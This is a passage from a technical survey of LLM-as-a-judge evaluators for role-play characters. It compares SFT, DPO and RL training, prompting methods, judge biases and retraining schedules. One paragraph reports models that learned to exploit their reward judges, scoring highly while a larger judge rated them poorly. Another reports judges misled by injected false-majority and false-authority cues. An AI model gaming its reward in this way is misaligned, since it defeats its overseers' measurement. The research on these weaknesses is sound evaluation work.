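|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 6.7 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networks | 11.5 | 8.4 | 1.7 |
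| Search and information | 18.5 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

A straight line accounts for 53% of the variation in the SFT gains (R² = 0.53), but with only five points, chance would produce a fit at least that close about one time in six. A line fits RL's lead much more closely (R² = 0.95), though that fit uses the same five domains. SFT improved the judge in every domain. The results are some evidence that SFT teaches less about hard comparisons, but they don't show that it damages reasoning.

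The two versions differ in the order of reasoning and scoring as well as in training method. In one test item, a user asks for study notes on the history of the United States. One answer is vague and repetitive, and the other lists dated events. The SFT judge gave both answers 5 and then wrote a short explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the scores. The RL judge first noted the repetition and a wrong founding date, then gave 2 and 9. RL's advantage could therefore come partly from reasoning before the verdict, which SFT could also teach if the training examples were written that way.

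### Two judges that both reason first

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison of training methods. The team trained Llama models with RL on 22,000 pairs of responses. For mathematics questions, the worse response was a wrong solution. For ordinary chat, a model altered the user's request and answered the altered version, producing a fluent response that was off the point. Every pair therefore had a known winner, so the reward could be 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.

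EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that also reasons before its verdict, was trained on the same pairs with DPO. The table also includes a version of Llama trained with SFT on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, not on judgements. PPE Correctness is a larger test, with about 12,700 pairs in which one response is right. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Training | JudgeBench, 8B | JudgeBench, 70B | PPE Correctness, 8B | PPE Correctness, 70B |
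|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 48.6 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.5 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 71.1 |
| DPO on judgements (EvalPlanner) | 30.2 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 70.2 |
| RL on judgements (J1) | 42.0 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 72.9 |

RL produced the best judge at both sizes. For the smaller model, its lead over DPO on JudgeBench is more than three standard errors. For the larger one, the 3.4-point lead on JudgeBench could be chance, but the 2.7-point lead on PPE Correctness is too large to be chance. The small drops in JudgeBench score after SFT and DPO could also be chance, so neither method clearly damaged the judge.

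Changing the answer format had an effect as large as training. When Whitehouse and colleagues asked the untrained 8-billion-parameter model to score each response separately, its JudgeBench accuracy rose from 32.3% to 46.3%. RL brought accuracy to 42.0% for a judge that chose between two responses and 57.7% for one that scored them separately. Separate scores can't change with the order of the responses, which removes one source of error.

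RL can also work without any examples from a stronger judge. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes judges that can run code to check an answer. At 4 billion parameters, the judge trained with RL alone did 1.2% better than one that also learned from a small set of examples.

A judge's reasoning makes the most practical difference when its scores are used as rewards to train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models this way with small tuned judges, then checked the results with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. Models trained against judges that didn't reason learned to exploit them, earning high rewards but poor ratings from the larger judge. With reasoning judges, the larger judge's ratings rose along with the rewards. This is encouraging, but the larger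 judge is also a model, and the trained models may have found ways to score well with both.

### More consistent, if not always more accurate

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) measures judges' consistency with Sage, a test that needs no human labels. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, and its inconsistency is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree about which answer is better. In the harder version, one model wrote all six answers, so they differ less in quality.

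| Starting model | Inconsistency before tuning (%) | Tuned judge | Inconsistency after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | M-Prometheus-3B | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | JudgeLRM-3B | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | M-Prometheus-7B | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 | JudgeLRM-7B | 64.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.5 | Prometheus-7B-v2.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | Skywork-Critic-8B | 44.0 |

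Five of the six judges became more consistent, but on the hard pairs most were still no better than choosing at random, which would be inconsistent 50% of the time. The untuned models were worse than random because they tended to favour one position. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any judge training, was inconsistent on 25.0% of the pairs.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. One that always prefers the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, and so would one that calls every pair a tie. Feng and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to make fewer errors on questions with known answers, but they tested 13 general models, not the tuned judges.

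JudgeLRM-3B is the exception in the table, although Chen, Hu and colleagues found that RL made it much better on the PandaLM test. Feng and colleagues suggest that it learned biases from its training data and that small models are more vulnerable to this. If they are right, RL doesn't prevent a judge from learning biases in its training data.

### Judges that keep their general ability

A judge may need abilities it never used in training, such as solving a problem before checking someone else's solution. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve these abilities. They trained a judge, RISE, from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B in two stages.

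The first stage trained the judge with SFT on judgements in which GPT-4o reasoned step by step before its verdict. A model rewrote the judging prompts to vary the criteria, language and output format. About one example in five was ordinary chat. In the second stage, the judge wrote several judgements of harder pairs, and DPO trained it to prefer those with the right verdict.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two responses, Qwen's own instruction-tuned model scored 87.0%. RISE scored 87.7% after SFT, which imitates GPT-4o's judgements, and 92.7% after adding DPO, which compares right and wrong judgements. DPO on the instruction-tuned model, without SFT, reached 91.8%. Most of the improvement in judging therefore came from DPO, and little from SFT.

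RISE averaged 83.4 on seven tests of general ability, compared with 83.1 for Qwen's instruction-tuned model. It scored 0.8 points lower on grade-school mathematics and the same on BIG-Bench Hard. Yu, Sun and colleagues say judge training improved general ability, but don't report scores for the raw model they started from. The results do show that a specialised judge can be about as capable as a general assistant of the same size.

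RISE also judged about equally well with three different prompts, two of them in Chinese, unlike the judges that Huang and colleagues tested. Its varied training prompts are a plausible reason, but RISE is also larger and started from a much better model, and Yu, Sun and colleagues didn't train a version with a single prompt for comparison.

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) goes further and reports that training a model as a judge also improved its own answers. The model was trained with RL to pick the better answer to questions about images, using about 40,000 comparisons with their GPT-written explanations removed. It improved at judging and at a wide range of other tasks. Rewarding correct verdicts can therefore strengthen reasoning that a model also uses elsewhere, at least in models that work with images.

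### Tuning, narrow data or the SFT objective?

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the early judges' failures. Skywork's judges, J1 and even the SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B judged better than their starting models, and RISE kept its general ability.

The evidence against narrow data is stronger. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) compares fine-tuned judges with their starting models, which Huang and colleagues did not do. Its judges read the record of a task that an AI agent failed and name the step where the agent went wrong. The judges learned a shortcut from the training data, relying on the point in the record where the agent's written reasoning stopped. When the researchers let the task continue past that point, leaving the error where it was, the tuned judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter model's score had fallen by only 4.5 points before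 tuning, which suggests that it barely used the shortcut then.

This probably also explains the results on LLMBar. If the better answers in a judge's training data are usually the more polished ones, the judge can reduce its loss by learning to recognise polish. RL would reward the same shortcut because it leads to the right verdict on most training pairs, and JudgeLRM-3B may have learned it this way.

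SFT seems to make narrow data more harmful. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges of images and text on several tasks, then tested them on a benchmark with an unfamiliar pairwise format. The RL judge adapted, but the SFT judge struggled even though it had been trained to apply the same criteria. As in *JudgeLRM*, the RL judge also wrote out its reasoning, which may account for some of the difference.

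*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) offers similar evidence from outside judging. It trained models on one narrow task and tested them on a range of others. Every version that began with SFT scored below the untrained model, even when RL followed, while every version trained with RL alone scored above it. The researchers think SFT tied the model to the form of its example answers, so it could no longer produce the other formats the tests required. All six forms of example answer they tried lowered the scores. Training on more varied tasks reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

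RISE suggests that SFT can be safe when the examples include reasoning, varied prompts and ordinary chat, but it can't show which of these matters. To find out, researchers could train the same starting model on the same comparisons by SFT and by RL, with reasoning before the verdict in both cases, and repeat this with uniform and varied prompts. They would need to test every version, and the starting model, on unfamiliar judging formats and on reasoning problems that involve no judging.

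## How far do prompting and longer reasoning get without training?

Training a judge can take thousands of human judgements. A developer can avoid collecting them by giving a general model the character's profile, the dialogue and clear criteria. A strong model prompted this way often agrees with people about which of two replies is better. It has more trouble when the replies differ subtly, or when it has to score a single reply with nothing to compare it to. Longer instructions often make a judge stricter or more lenient without making it more accurate.

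### A judge with the full context

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* used a negotiation exercise from a company that makes communication-training software. A human-written script supplied the virtual character's 23 lines, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote an alternative to each. Each of the 38 participants saw about half of the exercise, chose the line that fitted better in each turn, and then rated both. In 20 of the 23 turns, fewer than half chose the model's line.

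Gemini 2.0 Flash received the same background as the participants, including the scenario, the roles and the goals of the conversation. It judged each pair 50 times, with the two lines in random order, and the researchers compared its share of votes for each line with the share of people who chose it. The two shares correlated at 0.66. This is useful agreement, but with only 23 turns the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.8.

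Rating lines separately was harder. Without examples, Gemini's ratings of overall quality correlated with people's at 0.63 for the scripted lines but at zero for the model-written ones. This is a serious weakness because a role-play judge usually has to rate model output. Adding six lines with human ratings to the prompt raised the correlation across all lines from 0.52 to 0.66 and greatly improved agreement on the model-written lines. Solved examples had also raised accuracy on PersonaEval.

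However, the examples came from the same conversation that Gemini was judging, so they may have taught it about that scene as well as the raters' standards. The researchers later used the method in three other scenarios but collected no human ratings there to check it. The choice of model also mattered. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.23.

### Too little or too much of a profile

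A judge with the full context still has to decide how much of it a reply should use. If Ron's profile says he plays chess, a reply about Malfoy doesn't need to mention chess, but his reply to an invitation to play probably should.

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgement with AI assistants rather than fictional characters. The "profile" is what a user has told the assistant over several conversations. In one of the 403 scenarios, a user insists on a fully online college course, later says a hybrid one would be fine, and then asks for recommendations. A good reply considers hybrid courses instead of still ruling them out.

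Every scenario has one appropriate reply and one with a single deliberate error. The judge sees one reply at a time and says whether it uses the user's information properly, too little or too much. Some flawed replies use one fact too much and another too little, as in the college example, so for these both "too little" and "too much" count as correct.

Two graduate students judged both replies in 100 of the scenarios. The table compares them with four models on the same replies. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of errors each judge recognised, and the fourth shows how often it objected to an appropriate reply. The last column shows the share of all 200 verdicts that were correct, calculated from the published rates.

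| Judge | Too little use | Too much use | Misapplied | False alarms | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 26.0 | 71.0 |
| GLM-5 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 11.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0 | 32.5 | 29.2 | 1.0 | 64.0 |
| People (average of two) | 94.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 5.5 | 85.3 |

A judge that approved every reply would get 50% of the verdicts right. People did 11 points better than GLM-5, the best model by this measure, and their lead was largest in noticing when a reply used too little information. In one scenario, a mother has repeatedly mentioned her daughter's severe peanut allergy. She asks whether the girl could use a gym's nutrition station, and the assistant recommends it. The reply reads well, so a judge has to notice that it leaves out the allergy.

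Kimi K2.5 caught more cases of excessive use than people did, but it also wrongly flagged a quarter of the appropriate replies. What counts as excessive is partly a matter of taste. When the two students separately judged how much influence each piece of information should have, their answers matched exactly only 70% of the time.

The models also confused the two kinds of error. When replies used too little information, the five models tested judged that they used too much in 26.6% of verdicts. A developer who relied on such verdicts to improve a character would change it in the wrong direction.

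When Liu and colleagues highlighted the relevant parts of the history, the four models in the table recognised only 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors. Changing the instructions mostly changed how readily the judges objected. When Kimi K2.5 had to identify the relevant evidence before its verdict, it recognised 71.0% of errors across the full benchmark instead of 66.5%, but its false alarms rose from 24.6% to 29.0%, and its share of correct verdicts stayed at 71%. Having the models fill in a table of which facts applied generally lowered both error recognition and false alarms. Identifying evidence first did help the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, which recognised 10 points more errors while its false alarms rose by 3.5 points.

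The answer format made a larger difference. When the judges compared the two replies directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, the appropriate reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and scored lower in only about 1%. Either the judges often missed the difference or the scale was too coarse to show it. Direct comparison would help a developer choose between two drafts, but a judge monitoring a live conversation usually has only one reply to assess.

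The four models date from early 2026 or before. Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but did not report its scores separately, so the table may not include the best score they found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the dialogues and replies, and its deliberate errors may be tidier than those in real conversations.

### Breaking the judgement into smaller questions

Instead of asking for one overall score, a developer can ask about separate aspects of a reply. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, propose a method called PRISM, which asks a judge about three of them:

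- task framing, or what the reply is trying to achieve
- interpersonal stance, or how the speaker relates to the other person
- linguistic style.

For each aspect *d*, the judge reads three descriptions: *A* fits the persona, *B* is unclear or mixed, and *C* doesn't fit. For the stance of a very agreeable person, *A* is warm and accommodating, while *C* is blunt. The judge doesn't write a score. PRISM reads the model's log-score *s* for each label, turns the three log-scores into probabilities, and averages the probability of *A* over the three aspects:

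$$q_d(A) = \frac{e^{s_d(A)}}{e^{s_d(A)} + e^{s_d(B)} + e^{s_d(C)}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_d q_d(A)$$

Suppose one reply from Ron gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and another gets 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. Their PRISM scores would be 0.70 and 0.67, but a judge using a five-point scale might give both a 4.

Li and colleagues compared PRISM with a plain prompt and a step-by-step prompt that named the same three aspects. Both prompts asked for a score from 1 to 5. In the hard test, the wrong options were nearly right. For example, when a friend congratulates someone on finishing a book, the agreeable reply is full of gratitude, while an extravert's reply proposes dinner and drinks that night. In the character test, judges scored four possible replies from a character such as Pinocchio.

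The pair scores in the table show how often the right option outscored a wrong one, with half credit for a tie. The group scores show how often the right option outscored every wrong option, with no credit for a tie. All figures are percentages, and the human figures come from 50 groups in each test.

| Judge and method | Hard test, pairs | Hard test, groups | Character test, pairs | Character test, groups |
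|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, plain prompt | 71.7 | 36.5 | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5, step by step | 68.8 | 28.4 | 85.1 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5, PRISM | 80.9 | 68.2 | 91.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 78.9 | 44.6 | 92.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 79.1 | 46.6 | 93.6 | 73.0 |
| People | 90.5 | 75.0 | 96.9 | 87.0 |

On the hard test, Qwen2.5 with PRISM beat GPT-5.4 by more than 20 points on groups but by less than 2 on pairs. Most of its lead on groups therefore seems to come from avoiding ties, since a five-point scale produces many and averaged probabilities almost none.

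PRISM did more than break ties, though. In an easier test with only one wrong option, Qwen2.5 scored the right option higher in 77.8% of cases with the plain prompt. The published figures imply that it scored the two equally in 16.1% and the wrong option higher in 6.1%. With PRISM, it was right in 97.6% of cases and wrong in 2.4%. Breaking the plain prompt's ties at random would have raised accuracy to only about 86%.

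The improvement may have little to do with combining three aspects. On the hard test, Llama and Mistral ranked pairs about as well with their best single aspect as with all three. On the character test, style alone worked better than the average (92% compared with 87% for Mistral). PRISM also gives the judge descriptions of a fitting and an unfitting reply, and it uses probabilities instead of whole-number scores. The comparison doesn't include a plain prompt scored from probabilities, which would help show which of these changes matters.

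Telling a judge to consider the three aspects was not enough. The step-by-step prompt barely changed GPT-5.4's results on the hard test and made Qwen2.5's worse. PRISM needs access to the model's probabilities, so it is most practical with open models.

### Longer reasoning and its biases

A developer could instead choose a reasoning model, since these models scored best on PersonaEval and JudgeBench. But long reasoning can still lead a judge to a bad verdict. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on general text and factual questions by adding misleading material to the prompt.

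They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without explicit reasoning. They also compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The table shows results from one of their four sets of paired replies, where several of the effects were especially large. The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers

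- claimed that most people favoured the wrong reply
- added a false expert endorsement of the wrong reply
- put an irrelevant sentence into the right reply.

The last column shows how much more accurate the judge was when the right reply came second instead of first.

| Judge | False majority | False authority | Distraction | Right reply second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −11 | +14 | −24 | −14 |
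| Llama 3.3 70B | −56 | +2 | −20 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | −44 | +5 | −4 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −45 | +3 | −30 | +54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −36 | +13 | −12 | +25 |

The false majority greatly reduced the accuracy of both reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the judges no more robust to this bias, but their figures suggest that it gave some protection. Across the four sets of replies, the reasoning models lost less accuracy than their non-reasoning counterparts in seven of eight comparisons. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost the least on all four sets, so robustness also depends on other factors.

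The smaller effects may be noise, and the surprising gains from false authority may be partly chance, because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on this set ranged from 54% to 70% across the four experiments even before the researchers added anything misleading. On factual questions, however, false authority harmed every judge. DeepSeek-R1 lost fewer points on average than DeepSeek-V3 (11 compared with 22), but the reasoning version of Llama lost more than the original (20 compared with 14).

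DeepSeek-R1 favoured whichever reply came second, though much less than DeepSeek-V3 did. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models treat later text as the conclusion of earlier reasoning. When the researchers put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two replies, the DeepSeek models favoured the second one more strongly. Characters in dialogue often hesitate in similar words, so a model judging role-play might encounter such a cue by accident.

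A prompt can reduce some of these biases. On one set of replies, the five judges averaged 47% accuracy when shown the false majority. Their accuracy rose to 57% with a general instruction to check for bias, 66% with a warning about specific biases, and 74% with five solved examples. On chemistry questions, however, the general instruction worked better than the warning. None of the three methods reduced position bias much, but a developer can reduce it more simply by asking for a verdict in both orders.

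*Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) takes a similar approach for companions in games. Its prompt tells the judge not to reward length or enthusiasm for its own sake, and describes what each range of scores means. A typical acceptable reply should get about 5 or 6, which counters judges' tendency to give nearly everything a high score. The researchers use these scores only to flag weak replies for people to review.

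### Does it help to give the judge a persona?

Many prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as a subject expert. A developer might also tell a judge to think as the character, hoping it will better recognise a good performance. Two studies of expert roles found mostly modest effects on average accuracy, but both tested question answering rather than judging.

Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, had a model choose a suitable expert for each question and then answer as that expert. The role lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets, by at most 3 points each, but the model's average over all 12 rose slightly, from 78.1% to 78.4%. GPT-4's average rose from 76.2% to 84.7%, mostly because its score on one task, joining the last letters of several words, rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 8B scored 86.4% on that task without a role, so GPT-4 probably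 had the ability already but had been answering in an unsuitable way.

A role can change many individual answers while barely changing the average score. On AQuA, a set of maths problems, the role changed 15.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.8% from right to wrong. Some of these answers would probably have changed anyway if the model had tried again. Still, a role could change many of a judge's verdicts without changing the judge's overall accuracy.

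Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) compared plain and role prompts in *Cognitive Enhancement*, testing six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a smaller, revised version. English role prompts lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 0.2 points on both tests, but raised Qwen3-32B's by 1.5 and 1.8 points. Llama 3 8B gained 0.7 points on MMLU and lost 1.5 on MMLU-Redux.

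Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a role helps only when the model understands both the role and the role's field. The trend within the Qwen3 family fits this, but the language of the prompt could matter more than the role. When the role instruction was in Khmer and the questions were still in English, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 53.9% to 24.9%, about the same as guessing.

These results give little reason to expect a large benefit from telling a judge it is an expert. Telling it to be Ron might even hurt if the judge then graded by Ron's opinions instead of the developer's criteria.

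Role prompts are more useful for finding out why a role-tuned model judges badly. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so any harm it does disappears when the developer removes the prompt. Suppose a starting model identifies 45% of speakers with a plain prompt and 41% when it also has to play Ron. Playing the role lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points without changing its weights.

Suppose the role-tuned version scores 39% with the plain prompt. If an instruction to step out of character raises its score to 44% but doesn't help the starting model, most of the loss came from staying in character. If its score stays at 39%, training may have done damage that a prompt can't undo. But the model may also have stayed in character despite the instruction, since Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments with warmth suggest that training can instil a persona more firmly than a prompt does.

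### Do the 2025 results still hold?

In 2025, general models often misidentified speakers on PersonaEval and often disagreed with people's preferences on RoleRMBench. Newer models do better on other tests when good and bad replies differ clearly, but people still judge close cases better. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.4 ranked 98.5% of pairs correctly on Li and colleagues' easy test, compared with 99.6% for people. It trailed people by 3 points on the character test and by 11 on the hard test. These tests differ from those of 2025, so the results don't show how much the models have improved.

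Agreement with human ratings also varies widely between judges. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had models play ordinary people in simulated social situations and compared judges' scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.48 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.67 for Qwen3-32B. A panel of all three, with GPT-4o-mini settling large disagreements, reached 0.68, barely better than Qwen3-32B alone. DeepSeek-R1's low score is not strong evidence against reasoning models, because the judge may have been a small version. The paper doesn't give its size, but the version tested as a role-player had only 8 billion parameters.

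*TRACE Bench* (2026) notes that even specialised role-play judges vary in how well they agree with people, depending on the task, the criteria and the prompt. A good result in one study therefore doesn't show that the same judge will work elsewhere.

*ANIMASK* (2026) sets a useful standard for such checks by requiring a judge to agree with the majority of human annotators at least as well as the annotators agree with one another. GPT-5.1, the judge in *From Facts to Insights*, would narrowly miss a similar standard. Its correlation with the average of the two annotators' scores works out at about 0.86, compared with 0.88 between the annotators.

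High agreement can also come from an easy comparison. In *EvolvingWorld*, Claude 4.6 Sonnet compared two models' long role-play simulations and agreed with the human majority on 95% of samples. The human majority preferred one model in 95% of the samples and Claude preferred it in all of them, so a judge that always picked that model without reading the simulations would have scored just as well.

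## When is a specialised evaluator worth building?

A specialised evaluator makes most sense for a narrow job with stable criteria, plenty of labelled examples and a large number of items to grade. Without these, a prompted general model is usually the better starting point, because it needs no further training and follows new criteria as soon as someone rewrites the prompt. If a developer trains an evaluator, the training data should consist mainly of judgements rather than character dialogue.

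### The choice by job

| Job | Labels for a tuned judge | Cost per judgement | Privacy and reproducibility | Changing the criteria | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with checkable answers | Often cheap, since each item has a right answer | Low with a small model | Matter most for private text and audits | New categories need new labels | Tuned judge, once labels exist |
| Matching an audience's taste | Tens of thousands of human choices | Less important than accuracy | Matter because user chats are often private | New tastes need new human choices | Tuned judge, if a prompted one disagrees with the audience |
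| Grading in high volume | Depends on the task | Decisive | Local grading avoids sending out millions of chats | Each change may mean retraining | Small tuned judge that passes doubtful cases to a stronger model |
| Grading models that don't exist yet | New labels for each generation of models | Less important than accuracy | A fixed judge gives comparable scores but goes out of date | A new prompt takes effect at once | Prompted general model |

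Role identification is a classification task with checkable answers, and the labels can come from a novel wherever the narrator names the speaker. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a similar task, sorting financial headlines into 35 types of event. They used LoRA and 200,000 headlines labelled by a larger model. Training on the labels alone improved accuracy and especially calibration, and left general abilities close to their original level. Adding the larger model's reasoning to the training data gave worse results on the headlines.

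Training on reasons can help in other classification tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained models to recognise unsafe prompts and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when the training examples included a reason with each verdict. A developer should probably try training both with and without reasons.

Matching an audience's taste takes more human work. RoleRM learned from hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, and ordinary training worked badly with ChARM's much smaller set. If a prompted model already agrees with the audience about as often as its members agree with one another, training will improve it little. Tastes also change, and if users tire of long replies, a tuned judge will keep rewarding long replies until someone collects new preference pairs and retrains it. A prompted judge only needs a new rubric. Feng and colleagues found that a judge's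 verdicts were more consistent when it wrote out its criteria before comparing answers.

For high-volume grading, the developer can calculate when training pays for itself. If building the judge costs *F*, and each judgement costs *c*_g with a general model and *c*_t with the tuned one, the number of judgements needed to break even is

$$N = \frac{F}{c_g - c_t}$$

Suppose labels, training and testing cost $25,000, a general model costs 1 cent per judgement and the tuned model costs 0.1 cent. The developer breaks even after about 2.8 million judgements. If retraining costs $8,000 twice a year, the developer needs about another 1.8 million judgements a year to cover it. A developer who needs only 100,000 judgements a year should use the general model, which would cost $1,000 a year.

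A small model can also be faster. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), small tuned models translated English sentences into formal logic about as accurately as the best commercial models tested. The two fastest tuned models took about 1.6 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.4. Translation is a different task from judging, but it is similarly narrow.

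### Keeping the judge fixed

Privacy and reproducibility depend on who controls the judge's weights, though developers often cite them as reasons to train a judge. An untuned open model on the developer's own hardware also keeps conversations private and stays fixed, while a model behind a company's API may change or disappear.

Changing the judge can change the results a great deal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2 score the same proposals. Switching to 3.2 replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, and 3.2 gave 93% of all the proposals the same score.

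Newer versions of a model aren't always better judges either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust improvement. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) also found no consistent gain from newer versions when the prompt stayed the same. A developer who upgrades a prompted judge therefore needs to test it again, though testing takes far fewer resources than retraining.

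### How long does a tuned judge last?

A judge learns from the output of the models available at the time, and may later have to grade output from very different models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much this matters. They divided nine models into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. For each question, they paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model. As in *JudgeBench*, a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%.

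They trained judges from Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B in three ways: SFT on correct judgements written by GPT-4o, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements, and a combination of the two. They then measured four things:

- Newer generators: how a judge trained on older models' answers scores on newer models' answers, compared with its score on older ones.
- Gain from retraining: how much better a judge trained on newer answers grades newer answers than the outdated judge does.
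- Older generators: how much better or worse the retrained judge grades older answers than the outdated judge does.
- Unseen questions: how a judge scores on questions absent from its training, compared with new answers to questions it has seen.

After combined training on older answers, the Mistral-24B judge scored 71.4% on answers from older models but 65.2% on answers from newer ones. Retraining it on newer answers raised its score on the newer models' answers to 71.1%.

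The table shows the average change in percentage points for the three models on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Measure | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer generators | −3.0 | −3.4 | −4.3 | −3.5 |
| Gain from retraining | +1.1 | +5.2 | +5.8 | n/a |
| Older generators | −2.3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | n/a |
| Unseen questions | −2.5 | −5.8 | −6.3 | −0.3 |

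Individual judges lost 0.9 to 6.2 points on answers from newer models. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that judges generalise poorly to newer models. But the untuned models lost about as much, so newer models' answers may simply be harder to judge. The gain from retraining, which ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points, is better evidence that a judge has gone out of date, because both judges are tested on the same answers.

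The loss on unseen questions comes from training, since the untuned models barely changed. The loss reached 10.2 points for one judge. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate how well it works on new ones.

Even the outdated judges scored 6 to 28 points higher than the models they started from on newer models' answers to unseen questions. An outdated judge can therefore still be useful, though a newer general model may be better by then.

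These results give a rough estimate of how often to retrain a judge. Most of the older generators came out in mid-2024 and the newer ones between September 2024 and March 2025, about six months later. Retraining added an average of 4.1 points on DeepScaleR and 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in 14 fields. If a judge falls behind at a steady rate, a developer who can accept a two-point loss should retrain every three to five months, while one who can accept a four-point loss could wait six to nine.

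This estimate is uncertain because the newer generators were often also larger, and because role-play doesn't have right answers as mathematics does. A developer whose own character model rarely changes could wait longer. Retesting the judge whenever a new generator arrives is safer than retesting on a fixed schedule.

Further training may not make an old judge as accurate as a new one. Singh and colleagues trained their older DPO judges further on newer answers and write that this removed most of the advantage of training new ones, but their scores on unseen questions don't support that. On newer answers, the extra training raised Llama's accuracy from 33.9% to 37.2% and Mistral-24B's from 65.4% to 66.1%, and left Ministral's at about 54.8%. Judges trained from scratch on newer answers scored 40.9%, 69.7% and 59.2%. However, the extra training was shorter than training from scratch, so more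 of it might help.

### Supplying role knowledge without training

The safest way to give a judge knowledge about a character is to put it in the prompt, because this leaves the weights unchanged. If the source is too long for the prompt, a retrieval system can search it and add only the relevant passages. The hints in *CharacterBench* improved GPT-4o's judgements, but a real retrieval system would sometimes find the wrong passage.

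*PHASE-Tree* (2026) supplies a character's changing state to a role-playing model either as text or through an adapter that another network generates from the profile. The adapter shortens the prompt, but *PHASE-Tree* mainly validates the text version.

A developer who already has a role-tuned model can give its answers to the original model as context. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the tuned model answers first, and the original model reads that answer before giving its own. Averaged over 19 pairs of models, this method kept 92% of the gains from tuning and stayed within 2.2 points of the original models on general ability.

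One test checked whether models trained to estimate nutrition could still recognise messages that didn't mention food. The starting models recognised 98.8% of these messages, the tuned models 22.6%, and the two-step method 98.0%. For role-play, the tuned model could explain how Ron would probably react, and the starting model could then grade the reply. This requires two model calls per judgement, and nobody appears to have tried it for judging characters.

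### Protecting reasoning during training

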